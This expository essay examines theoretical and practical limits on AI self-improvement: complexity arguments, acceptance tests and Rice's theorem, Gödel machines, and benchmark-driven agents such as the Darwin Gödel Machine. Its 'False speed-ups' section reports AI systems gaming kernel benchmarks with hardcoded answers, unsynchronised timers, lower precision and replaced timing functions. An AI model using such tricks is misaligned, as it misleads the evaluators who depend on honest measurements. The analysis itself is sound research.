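Yudkowsky replied to a very similar argument in 2008. A program that solves the halting problem for all programs up to a certain size must itself be about that complex. Some people infer from this that a mind must take in complexity from outside to get better at mathematics, and therefore that a closed system can't improve itself. Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur because it treats a necessary condition as a sufficient one. The theorem doesn't imply that a program with more bits solves more problems. For example, Yudkowsky would be astonished if any 500-state Turing machine solved the halting problem for every machine of up to 50 states.

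It is also unclear how observing the world could supply this kind of knowledge. Yudkowsky imagines a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers to halting problems. An observer who couldn't already check the answers would have no reason to trust the light. If the sky displayed a proof instead, the observer could check it, but a closed machine with enough memory could have found the same proof by searching through all possible proofs. Yudkowsky argues that observation is useful for finding out where in the universe one is, but not very useful for learning mathematics that one couldn't work out without it.

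In one of his examples, a program of 400 bits simulates a universe where life evolves, spreads across galaxies and does mathematics for a very long time. The civilization as a whole has a complexity of about 400 bits, far less than that of the programmer, who is one particular person with a particular brain. But that is no reason to think the programmer is the better mathematician.

Yudkowsky does accept that a self-improving mind without senses shouldn't be able to get beyond the level of such a civilization, and so shouldn't be able to find the busy beaver number for 100 states. But he sees no reason to think that humanity will do any better, even though it can look at the stars.

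### Mahoney's logarithm and Yampolskiy's list

Academic versions of the argument came later. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists many possible limits on self-improvement, including the claim that a Turing machine can't output a machine more complex than itself. Yampolskiy credits this claim to Matt Mahoney, a member of the SL4 mailing list. In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Mahoney asked for a simulation in which agents make themselves more intelligent. He excluded agents that receive outside information on how to improve, and agents that change at random while an outside test selects the best.

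Mahoney later proposed his own model, in which a goal gives a score to each possible output. A program improves itself recursively if it prints a program that does better at the same goal, which prints one that does better again, and so on without end. Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy takes this to mean that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

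The proof is sound, and it is essentially the derivation given above, in which the starting program and the number n determine the nth program. But it is misleading to call complexity "knowledge". By the same formula, AlphaZero would gain at most about 130 bits in 10²⁰ games. If that counts as all the knowledge a program can gain about Go from so many games, then a program can gain very little knowledge and still become enormously better at the game.

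Mahoney called his self-improving program "rather trivial". In an exchange with Denis (2008) on the list, he agreed that his definitions didn't distinguish a program that rewrites itself from a simple program that pursues a goal and does better with more time. He wanted recursive self-improvement to mean improvement using only the information available at the start, so he excluded machine learning, human education and evolution. The logarithmic limit applies under that definition, but it doesn't apply to AI systems that learn from data they collect along the way.

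Yampolskiy also attempts a direct proof of impossibility. Let R be a program that can't solve a certain problem. If R modifies its own code and then solves the problem, the modification was part of R's way of solving it. So R could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption. But the proof uses "can't solve" to mean both that R's current code can't solve the problem and that R could never solve it, even by modifying itself. A program that can't solve a problem now may still be able to turn itself into one that can. By the proof's reasoning, nobody who can't read could ever learn to. Yudkowsky had already made fun of this idea in 2008, as the claim that "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist".

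Other limits on Yampolskiy's list are more serious, and they don't depend on K. Some problems leave nothing to improve. Researchers have completely solved checkers, for example, so no program can improve on the perfect play already available. Small errors that don't affect performance at first may build up over generations until the program fails. Returns may also diminish quickly. In one of his illustrations, an optimizing compiler run on its own source code might become 20 percent more efficient the first time and 3 percent the second, then stop improving after a few more rounds. Whether returns diminish this quickly depends on how many improvements there are to find, and only experience with particular systems can test that. Yampolskiy concludes that today's systems are probably very far from the ultimate limits.

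### Models that learn from their own output

The argument also has a statistical form, which applies to language models. These models learn to imitate a body of text, and a developer can train a new model on the previous one's output. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, originally argued that such training inevitably makes models worse as the share of genuine data approaches zero. The argument rests partly on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data can't add information about the data's source. This theorem is the statistical counterpart of the bound on K. The argument also rests on the claim that the variety of a model's output, measured by its entropy, falls by at least a fixed amount on average in every closed generation.

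A revised version, with two co-authors, withdraws several of these claims as too strong. One is that the share of genuine data has to stay above some fixed level. Let P be the true distribution of the data, Qₜ the distribution that model t has learned, and αₜ the share of genuine data, and suppose that each new model learns its mixture perfectly:

Qₜ₊₁ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ.

Each generation then multiplies the remaining error by 1 − αₜ. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error disappears in the limit even though the shares approach zero, and about a thousandth of the original error is left after a thousand generations. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the error remains forever. The outcome depends on how much genuine data the models receive in total.

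The revised version also omits the claim that the loss of entropy is fixed, because a model with almost no variety can lose very little. It also omits the claim that methods favouring short programs, which Zenil proposes as a remedy, can escape the data-processing inequality. The inequality applies to those methods too, and their advantage, if they have one, is that they find useful patterns with less computation.

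Two narrower results remain. If a model with distribution Q produces all the training text, the average error of a successor with distribution R is

H(Q) + D(Q‖R).

The entropy H(Q) doesn't depend on the successor, and D(Q‖R), which measures how far R is from Q, is zero only when they are the same. So the best successor is an exact copy, and pure imitation gives no direction for improving on Q. In practice the copy is also imperfect. If each generation adopts the frequencies in N samples from the previous one, variety shrinks by a fraction 1/N per generation on average. With 1,000 samples per generation, half of it is lost after about 700 generations.

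The result about imitation doesn't apply when something other than the model decides which outputs to keep. Zenil gives the examples of a chess program that plays itself, a theorem prover whose proofs go through a checker, and a program that rewrites code and measures how fast it runs. In all three, the machine may generate all the training data, but the rules of chess, the proof checker and the clock don't depend on the machine's outputs. Consistent with this, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that self-improvement works best where a formal verifier checks the results and worst where a model only assesses itself. So closed loops in Zenil's sense are a much narrower category than machines working on their own.

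### What a program has to observe

Anton's argument contains some truth. If someone flips a coin and hides it, a program cannot deduce which side is up, and neither can any successor it writes. A billion successors, each guessing once at a record of a million flips, would cover a negligible share of the possible records. The only practical way to learn the record is to look at it. Other facts of this kind include the positions of particular stars, the effects of a new drug on patients, and what people will buy next year, insofar as these don't follow from what the program already knows.

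Much of what a program might gain by improving itself doesn't require new facts. A program can contain the axioms of arithmetic without having derived all the theorems, and it can have access to a library it hasn't read. Zenil illustrates the difference with a list of n entries, all 0 except for a single 1 in an unknown place. The list determines where the 1 is, but a program that has checked only some of the entries may not have located it. With 1,024 entries, learning the position provides 10 bits of information, and checking half the list provides 5.5 bits on average. More computing lets the program extract more of the information it already holds, without violating any theorem.

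Discovering algorithms is mostly of this second kind. The rules of arithmetic determine whether a method multiplies two tables of numbers correctly and how many multiplications it uses, so a program without senses could in principle work out both. To work out how fast the method runs on a particular chip, the program would also need a detailed description of the chip. Without one, somebody has to run the code and time it. How well a new way of training a language model works also depends on the text the model learns from, and researchers usually find out by experiment.

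## Telling whether a change is an improvement

A machine needs a way to decide which changes to keep, whether it works out their effects by calculation or by experiment. An acceptance test is an automatic procedure that takes the current program and a proposed replacement, and accepts or rejects the replacement. The test may be a set of benchmark tasks, a proof checker, or another AI model that reviews the code. Programs can get worse if the test is too lenient, and stop improving if it is too strict.

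### A program that does the opposite

The theorem by Moser and colleagues implies that every fully automatic test has at least one of these faults. Their proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if, given the input 0, it eventually prints 1 and stops. It scores 0 if it does anything else, including running forever. A replacement is an improvement if it scores higher than the current program. The ideal test would always halt, and it would accept every improvement and nothing else.

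To see why no such test exists, suppose V is any test that always halts, and the current program p prints 0 and stops, so that it scores 0. Now suppose a replacement q runs V on the pair p and q. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can reconstruct its own text, so q can give V a copy of itself. If V accepts q, then q prints 0, so V has accepted a program that is no better than p. If V rejects q, then q prints 1, so V has rejected an improvement.

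This is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge, because "scores higher than p" is a property of what q computes. Their proof goes further by giving a specific program on which a given test fails. The same construction works for any score that depends only on what a program computes, as long as one program can score higher than another, so a more sophisticated measure of ability doesn't help.

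A search procedure that only has to find one improvement in a list, rather than judge every proposal correctly, still can't succeed on every list that contains one. Moser and colleagues show this even for a procedure S that can read the code that generates the list. Suppose S is looking for an improvement on a program p, and the list begins with a program q and repeats p in every later entry. The program q runs S on p and this list, then prints 0 if S selects q and 1 if S does anything else. If S selects q, then q prints 0 and is no better than p. Otherwise q prints 1, which makes it the only improvement on the list, and S has missed it.

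Randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a test flips coins, always halts, and gives the wrong verdict on any pair of programs with probability at most 1/3. An ordinary program could run the test on every possible sequence of flips and take the more common verdict, which would always be right. That program would be the ideal test, which doesn't exist. Keeping the test secret makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and anyone who sees enough verdicts may learn to predict them. The theorems don't cover a test that consults a person, because a person isn't a program that always halts. People might therefore do better, but this gap in the theorems isn't evidence that they can.

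### What a time limit changes

The proof works only because q may run for any length of time. Suppose instead that a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within T steps, and that the machine considers at most B proposals, each generated within a time limit. The machine can then run the current program and each proposal for T steps, and select the first proposal that scores higher than the current program. This procedure always halts, selects only improvements, and finds one whenever the proposals include one. The limits can differ from case to case, as long as a program can calculate them in advance.

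If T is a million and B is a thousand, the whole procedure may take about a billion steps. A program q that tries to run the procedure inside itself would need those billion steps before it could print anything, but it is allowed only a million. It therefore scores 0, and the procedure correctly does not select it.

No q can get around this by predicting the verdict. Suppose q is the only proposal and, within its million steps, prints 1 if the procedure will reject it and 0 otherwise. The procedure runs q for a million steps and accepts it exactly when it prints 1. Then q would have to print 1 exactly when it doesn't print 1, so no such q exists.

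But if the original q kept running past its limit, it would eventually find that the procedure hadn't selected it, and print 1. By the original score, which has no time limit, q is an improvement that the procedure missed, so the guarantee holds only for the time-limited score.

### A rising score and a falling one

Improving a program's time-limited score can even make the program worse. Moser and colleagues show this using the number of inputs for which a program prints 1 as its true score. The time-limited score includes only the inputs for which it prints 1 within T steps. Here are three programs and four inputs. "Fast" means the program prints 1 at once, "slow" means it prints 1 after more than T steps, and "wrong" means it prints 0.

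| Program | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | slow | slow | slow | slow | 0 | 4 |
| p₁ | fast | slow | slow | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| p₂ | fast | fast | wrong | wrong | 2 | 2 |

A test that uses the measured score accepts the changes from p₀ to p₁ and from p₁ to p₂, even though the true score falls from 4 to 2. With 2k inputs, the same construction lowers the true score from 2k to k in k steps. None of these programs refers to itself or to the test.

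How much this matters depends on how useful the slow answers are. If nobody would wait for them, the measured score is the one that matters. The damage is also bounded, because every fast success counts towards both scores and the true score therefore can't fall below the measured one. In the example the scores meet at 2, so if the measured score then rose to 3, the true score would have to rise to at least 3. Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the test with a longer time limit. In the example, this would give scores of 4, 3 and 2, and the machine could go back to p₀.

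### Changing only after a proof

The Gödel machine avoids harmful changes by proving that a change is useful before making it. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) requires a proof that running a particular rewriting program at a certain time will lead to higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility usually means the total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, so the time a change takes counts against it. The rewriting program may replace any part of the code, including the part that looks for proofs.

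A machine that leaves its code alone can still search further and make a better change later. A proof that changing now is better than leaving the code alone therefore shows that it is also better than waiting, and in this sense Schmidhuber calls the change "globally optimal". The new program may still not be the best possible one. The guarantee also depends on the axioms, and it doesn't hold if they describe the hardware or the environment incorrectly.

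To stay safe in this way, the machine has to ignore every improvement it can't prove. Moser and colleagues show that there are infinitely many such improvements when programs are scored by whether they eventually print 1. Let q be a program that prints 1. It improves on exactly those programs that never print 1. If the machine could prove every such case, we could find out whether any program p ever prints 1 by running p while listing all the proofs. Eventually either p would print 1 or a proof that it never does would appear. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. If only finitely many proofs were missing, we could add those cases to the list by hand, so infinitely many must be missing.

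For example, suppose the current program simulates Antihydra and prints 1 if it halts. A replacement that just prints 1 is almost certainly an improvement, but proving this would require proving that Antihydra runs forever. Schmidhuber also describes a less strict machine, which makes any change that it can prove won't make things worse. This machine would accept the replacement at once, because no program can score more than 1. With this score, it could accept every improvement, because running the replacement until it prints 1 proves that it does. But running a program doesn't help when the goal is for it never to do something, such as delete the wrong file, because no run is long enough to prove that it never will.

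Schmidhuber doesn't think Rice's theorem is much of an obstacle, because it concerns functions with infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine will encounter only finitely many events in its lifetime. The machine also doesn't need to calculate the exact utility of a change. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of one of its subroutines is worth the moment it takes to install the new code.

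The greater difficulty is that many useful changes have effects that nobody can derive from axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running software tests. The tool may help an AI system write code or just confuse the underlying language model, depending on how that model was trained and on the rest of the set-up.

### Benchmarks instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine therefore replaces proofs with benchmark scores. It starts with one coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The system rewrites this program, including its tools, instructions and working procedure, but never changes the language model.

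In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The agent examines records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature, and adds it to its own code. On the SWE-bench benchmark, the system tries the new agent on 10 tasks, and then on 50 more if it can still edit code. Agents that solve over 40 percent of these and rank in the top two get another 140. Any new agent that runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. This turned out to be useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a greedy version of the search reached only 39.7 percent on SWE-bench.

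The full system improved from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench in 80 rounds, over about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it improved from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. It learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9 percent of the Polyglot tasks, which weren't used in its development, so its improvement wasn't limited to one benchmark.

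Large improvements like these are much easier to detect with benchmarks than small ones. If an agent can solve half of all tasks of a given kind, its score on 60 random ones will typically be off by about six percentage points. Reliably detecting a one-point difference between two agents would take about 20,000 random tasks for each, if they worked on separate sets. The Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on the assumption that an agent that does better on coding tasks will be better at improving its own code.

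Later systems changed how the search works. The Huxley-Gödel Machine of 2025 rates an agent by how well its descendants do, and solved 56.7 percent of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. Its designers proved that exact knowledge of this rating would, under certain assumptions, be enough to simulate a Gödel machine, but in practice they can only estimate it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with the coding agent, as *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) reports. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, let agents learn from several failures at once and from other agents' attempts at the same task. They compared their system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using the same language model and the same number of test runs. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

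| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, using the agents developed on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |

Even the starting agent did better on SWE-bench than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent, probably because it used a newer language model. Comparing scores across papers is therefore a poor way to measure how much self-modification contributes. The last row shows that a 27-point gain on one benchmark can come with no gain on another. The small fall on SWE-bench Pro may be due to chance.

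In all these systems, people supply the benchmark. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) went further than most by letting a program rewrite the procedure that proposes changes to it. The programs added lasting memory and performance tracking to themselves, which also helped on new kinds of tasks. But the method of evaluation stayed fixed, and the paper states that its results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites experiments in which models that revised their own answers without outside feedback stopped improving after a few rounds or got worse.

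### False speed-ups

A program can run faster in a test because it skips work that the test doesn't check. The company Sakana AI built a system called the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) reports that when Sakana's researchers later re-examined this kind of work, they found that the benchmark had accepted kernels with false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Some of these kernels contained ready-made answers for the test inputs, and others left out work that made no difference on those inputs. Without the flawed tasks, the average speed-up fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times, so most, but not all, of the apparent gain was false.

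Other teams had similar problems. A graphics chip can work through several queues of instructions at once, and the timer in *CUDA-L1* (2025) originally waited only for the main queue. The system learned to put work in other queues, so the clock stopped before the work was finished. *CUDA-L1* fixed this by making the timer wait for every queue. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a newer benchmark for kernels, still had to reject 589 submissions, or 14.5 percent of the total, for exploiting the test. The most common trick was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required. In 134 cases the submitted code replaced the timing functions with ones that reported shorter times.

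None of this resulted from uncomputability. The guarantee for time-limited tests assumes that the machine simulates each proposal and reads off the result, so a proposal cannot tamper with the clock. These tests ran the kernels alongside the timer, and their designers had overlooked ways a kernel could interfere with it. Engineers can close such loopholes once they know about them, and they can also keep the test inputs secret. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) describes a system called AIDE² that accepts changes to itself only after a hidden evaluation. But a kernel that gives wrong answers only for rare inputs can still pass a hidden test. Ruling that out requires a proof that the old and new programs always give the same output. Such a proof is often feasible for short pieces of code.

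Speed and correctness at least have clear definitions. Cao and Yang (2026) point out in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that testing a biological hypothesis may take months, and that there may be no agreed way to judge a new scientific concept until people have found uses for it.

### Can anyone verify a system that keeps changing?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from Rice's theorem. It argues that the theorem is a structural obstacle to verifying any self-modifying system, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. The argument would also apply to correctness, because "safety" here can be any non-trivial property of what a program computes.

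Let Φ be a procedure that turns each version of a system into the next. For some versions, Φ preserves safety, meaning that the current and next versions are either both safe or both unsafe. Suppose that Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and that whenever two programs behave the same, Φ turns them into programs that also behave the same. Then whether Φ preserves the safety of a version depends only on what that version computes. By Rice's theorem, and under one further technical condition, no procedure can decide for every version whether Φ preserves its safety. Gumbau Mezquita adds that a second AI system can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the same theorem applies to the supervisor.

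The theorem is correct, but a system that keeps changing can still have a lasting certificate. For example, suppose a program is safe if it answers every input with a number and never answers 13, and suppose Φ adds 1 to all of a program's answers. This Φ meets the conditions of the theorem. For instance, it turns a program that always answers 12, which is safe, into one that always answers 13. No procedure can decide for every safe program whether its next version is safe, because that would require finding out whether the program ever answers 12. But if the system starts as a program that always answers 14, its next version always answers 15, the one after that always answers 16, and so on. It is easy to prove that every version is safe, even though the system's behaviour changes at every step.

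Another of Gumbau Mezquita's theorems shows that any test that checks a program's answers to finitely many inputs will accept a series of programs that give good answers to those inputs and bad answers to the rest. The kernels with ready-made answers show that this can happen in practice. But the theorem doesn't apply to tests that examine the code itself. For example, one can prove, without trying a single input, that a program which prints x + x always prints an even number when x is a whole number.

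So Rice's theorem rules out an automatic check that can tell in advance, for every system and every change, whether the system will stay safe. It doesn't rule out proving that a particular system will stay safe, allowing only changes from a limited set that provably do no harm, or requiring a proof with each change. Gumbau Mezquita regards the last two as sacrifices because they exclude some good changes. The sacrifice may be small for someone looking for faster algorithms, because they can discard any candidate they can't prove correct and try another.

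### Learning a rule and knowing that one has learned it

A machine can also have the right program without being able to tell that it is right. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) works out when a learner that asks a teacher about an unknown rule can safely stop asking.

In one example, a rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a whole number (possibly none) and gives 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are ones, and 0 otherwise. There are eight such rules. Suppose the correct rule selects the last two digits, and the learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary. The answers are 0, 1 and 1. The rule that selects only the third digit from the right gives the same answers, so the learner can't yet tell which of the two is correct.

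The question about 6 was wasted, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determine the answer for 6 under all eight rules. If the learner asks about 1 instead, only one rule fits all three answers, and the learner can be certain of giving the right answer for every whole number. It might have guessed the correct rule much earlier, but the last question guarantees that the guess is right.

That guarantee requires knowing in advance that only the last three digits matter. Lu proves that no general procedure can extract this kind of information from arbitrary code, even when there are just two candidate programs and both always halt. Such a procedure would have to tell whether the two programs always agree.

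Lu also measured how requiring certainty affects how often a learner can stop. In one experiment, 99 percent of the inputs came from a restricted set, so the learner rarely saw the others. A statistical rule let it stop once there was good evidence that its error rate was at most 2 percent. Under this rule, it stopped in 91 percent of trials, with an average error of about 0.3 percent. When it had to be certain about every possible input and couldn't choose its questions, it stopped in only 5 percent of trials. When it knew the structure of the problem and could choose its questions, it reached certainty every time, with at most 16 questions.

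## Searching with limited time

The uncomputability theorems depend on programs that may run for any length of time. If a machine considers only programs up to a fixed length, and stops each one after a fixed number of steps, it can find the best by trying them all. But each extra bit of program length doubles the number of candidates, so trying them all soon takes too long. How far machines can get therefore depends on how much of this work a cleverer search can avoid.

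### Sharing time among all programs

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that is, in one sense, nearly as fast as any possible method. It applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Suppose a computer can quickly evaluate some function g, and the task is to find, for a given x, a y with g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, y is a pair of numbers, g multiplies them together, and x is the product. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes Levin's method, which has three steps:

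1. Run all programs in parallel on the input x, and give each program p a share 2^−l(p) of the computing time, where l(p) is its length in bits.
2. Whenever a program halts with an output y, use its share to calculate g(y).
3. Stop as soon as g(y) = x, and print y.

The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another, which a suitable programming language can ensure.

Suppose that some program of l bits, running alone, would find a solution and check it in t seconds. After T seconds of the search, that program has had T × 2^−l seconds of computing time. So the search ends after at most

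T = 2^l × t

seconds, or earlier if another program succeeds first. The slow-down factor 2^l depends on the program but not on x. If some program factors n-digit numbers in time that grows like n³, then the time for Levin's search also grows no faster than n³, even though nobody has told it which program to use.

In practice the factor is ruinous. These are the waiting times for a program that would need one second on its own:

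| Length of the program | Time until the search finishes it |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 12 days |
| 30 bits | 34 years |
| 40 bits | 35,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10²² years |

The last figure is about three trillion times the age of the universe. A computer a million times faster would reach programs only twenty bits longer in the same time.

Levin's search works with any shares that add up to at most 1, not only 2^−l. A program that runs for t seconds and has share w finishes after at most t/w seconds. If an experienced programmer or a trained language model could give the right 100-bit program a share of one in a million, and that program runs for one second, the search would take 12 days. The extra computing time has to come from other programs, so this helps only if the guesses are good.

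Theorists often ignore constant factors, but these can be enormous, as a variant of Levin's search shows. The variant numbers all programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second step of those left over, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. Program k then gets one step in 2^k. For a program l bits long, k is roughly 2^l, so its share is far smaller than in Levin's search. Hutter points out that the variant is still slower than Levin's search only by a constant factor, because Levin's search is itself a program on the list and the variant runs it too. If Levin's search takes 1,000 bits to write, that constant is about 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

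### The fastest algorithm, plus a constant

Levin's search needs a quick way to check outputs, and many problems don't have one. If the question is whether any solution exists, for instance, the answer "no" comes with nothing to check. Hutter's own algorithm, called M, uses proofs about programs instead. It starts from any program p\* that solves the problem, however slowly, and splits the computer's time among three processes:

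- Process A, with 10 percent of the time, goes through all the proofs of a formal system. Whenever it finds a proof that some program p always gives the same output as p\*, and takes at most t_p(x) steps on every input x, it adds p and the time bound to a list.
- Process B, also with 10 percent, calculates these time bounds for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest one.
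- Process C, with 80 percent, runs that program for 1 step, then starts again and runs the current best for 2 steps, then 4, then 8, until one of them finishes.

Hutter proved that, for every program p that A would eventually list, the running time of M on x is at most

5 t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p.

The factor of 5 comes from process C. Restarting with doubled limits multiplies the running time by at most 4, and C gets four fifths of the computer's time, so the total factor is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5. The middle term is usually unimportant for very large inputs, because calculating a bound such as 2n³ takes far less time than running n³ steps. So for large enough inputs, M takes at most about five times as long as any program for the problem that has a proof of correctness and an easily calculated time bound, including programs that nobody has discovered yet.

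One of Hutter's examples is multiplying two n × n matrices. In 2002 nobody knew of a method whose running time grows almost as slowly as n^(9/4), as that of OpenAI's method does. Yet if M's formal system can express the proof of OpenAI's method, M's running time has grown at that rate all along. M's designer could prove that M was nearly as fast as the best provable method without knowing how fast that method was.

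The catch is c_p, the time that process A may need to reach the right proof. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, A may have to go through about 2^(L+1) others first, and c_p is about

40 × 2^(L+1) × L²,

times a further constant for checking proofs. A formal proof that fits in 1,000 characters has about 8,000 bits, which makes c_p larger than 10²⁴⁰⁰. The useful part of the running time would exceed this only for tables with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ rows. Theorists use the name galactic algorithm for one that wins only on inputs too large to occur in practice, and M is an extreme case. Hutter admits that the constants are "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning against ignoring them.

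M also doesn't contradict Blum's speed-up theorem, which concerns problems with no fastest program. M is one of the programs that solve such a problem, so some other program is exponentially faster than M. The formal system has no proof that this faster program is correct, because otherwise M would eventually find the proof and use the program.

### Exhaustive search on tiny pieces

Exhaustive search can be worthwhile when a larger algorithm first cuts the problem into very small pieces, as in the minimum spanning tree problem. A network has n points and m possible links, each with a price, and the task is to connect all the points at the lowest total price. In the comparison model, an algorithm can learn about the prices only by comparing two of them at a time. A strategy is then a decision tree, which specifies the first comparison and, for each result, the next one. The best decision tree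 for a network needs the fewest comparisons in the worst case.

Brute-force search through decision trees is hopeless even for modest networks. Six points have 15 possible links, and so 105 possible comparisons between pairs of links. A decision tree with up to 16 comparisons in a row has 65,535 positions for a comparison, which gives more than 10^132,000 candidate trees.

Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran nevertheless built such a search into an algorithm they published in 2002. Given a network of n points, the algorithm first finds the best decision tree for every network of up to about log log log n points. It then cuts the large network into pieces of that size, solves each piece with its decision tree, and merges the points this connects. Further steps repair the errors that the cutting introduced and leave a much smaller network, on which the algorithm repeats the procedure. With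 logarithms to base 2, log log log n is between 2 and 3 for a billion points, and passes 3 only at about 10⁷⁷ points, so the exhaustive search takes a negligible part of the total time.

For the same reason, it hardly helps with any network that could exist. Its value is that it let Pettie and Ramachandran prove that no algorithm in the comparison model is faster by more than a constant factor. The proof works because no strategy can solve the pieces with fewer comparisons, and the rest of the work takes a number of steps proportional to m. But they couldn't determine the running time, because it depended on the minimum number of comparisons, which was known only to lie between a multiple of m and a multiple of m × α(m, n). The function α grows so slowly that it stays below 5 for every network anyone could build.

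In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) proved in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that a fixed multiple of m comparisons is enough. According to Aaronson's post that month, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the three wrote that the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra had generated the main ideas. Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, explains that their result bounds the number of price comparisons, and that Pettie and Ramachandran's work turns this into a bound on running time. Both results therefore use the same comparison model, and the 2002 algorithm has always run in linear time, though nobody could prove it for 24 years. This route to linear running time still depends on the exhaustive search.

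According to Zadeh, Eriksson first gave an explicit bound of 944 comparisons per link, which Zadeh soon lowered to 5.824. Zadeh also proves that some networks need more than 1.641 comparisons per link, even if the algorithm can study the network's layout without a time limit before seeing any prices.

A small case shows how such a lower bound works. Suppose there are six points, with a link between every pair, making 15 links. The points can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. Suppose also that the links inside one group are the cheapest, those inside the other group are the next cheapest, and those between the groups are the most expensive. The solution then contains exactly one link between the groups, so it reveals the groups. Even an algorithm that knew the groups in advance would need 2 comparisons per group to find the most expensive link in each, and 8 to find the cheapest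 of the nine links between them. That makes 12 comparisons with two possible results each, so the decision tree needs at least 2¹² endpoints for each of the ten divisions, or 40,960 in total. Fifteen comparisons can lead to only 32,768 endpoints, so the algorithm sometimes needs at least 16, which is more than one per link.

### The shortest program that is fast enough

Levin's search and M try candidates in a fixed order, without using any information specific to the problem. For some problems, such as finding a short program for a given string, a method that avoids most of the candidates would be very useful.

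The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K^t(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps. Here t is usually a fixed function of the length of x, such as its square. A bounded search can compute K^t, but for a string of 1,000 bits it may have to run more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ programs.

A closely related problem concerns circuits, which are straight-line programs whose steps are simple logical operations, or gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. A table with one entry for each combination of inputs describes what a circuit should do. In the minimum circuit size problem, the input is such a table and a number s, and the question is whether a circuit with at most s gates produces the table. For example, the function that outputs 1 when at least two of its inputs a, b and c are 1 has a table of eight entries. The circuit

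(a AND b) OR (c AND (a OR b))

computes it with four gates, so for s = 4 the answer is yes.

A "yes" is easy to check by running the circuit on every row of the table. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions with this property, and P is the class of those that a program can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking 300 names is easy, but with three billion users there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying them all.

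Finding such groups, called cliques, is one of tens of thousands of NP-complete problems. These problems are all in NP and about equally hard. A polynomial-time method for one would give polynomial-time methods for all of them, and P would equal NP. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would have the same effect, even if the problem itself is not in NP. P versus NP was still open as of Fortnow's post of December 3, 2026, so NP-hardness is strong evidence, but not proof, that a problem has no fast general method.

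If P equals NP, then some program finds cliques in polynomial time whenever they exist. Levin's search, published in 1973, would already be such a program, because it is slower than the other only by a constant factor, but that constant makes it useless in practice.

*Learning with distributional inverters* (2021) calls it a major open question whether the minimum circuit size problem is NP-hard, and notes that the simple conversions in textbook proofs of NP-hardness can't settle it. The question is difficult partly because a proof of NP-hardness would have large consequences elsewhere. According to *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020), it would imply that some problems solvable in exponential time have no fast randomized algorithm that is always right, which theorists have long tried and failed to prove. Another reason to think the problem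 is hard comes from a proof, cited in *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness* (2016), that anyone who could solve it quickly could also factor large numbers quickly. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on factoring being hard.

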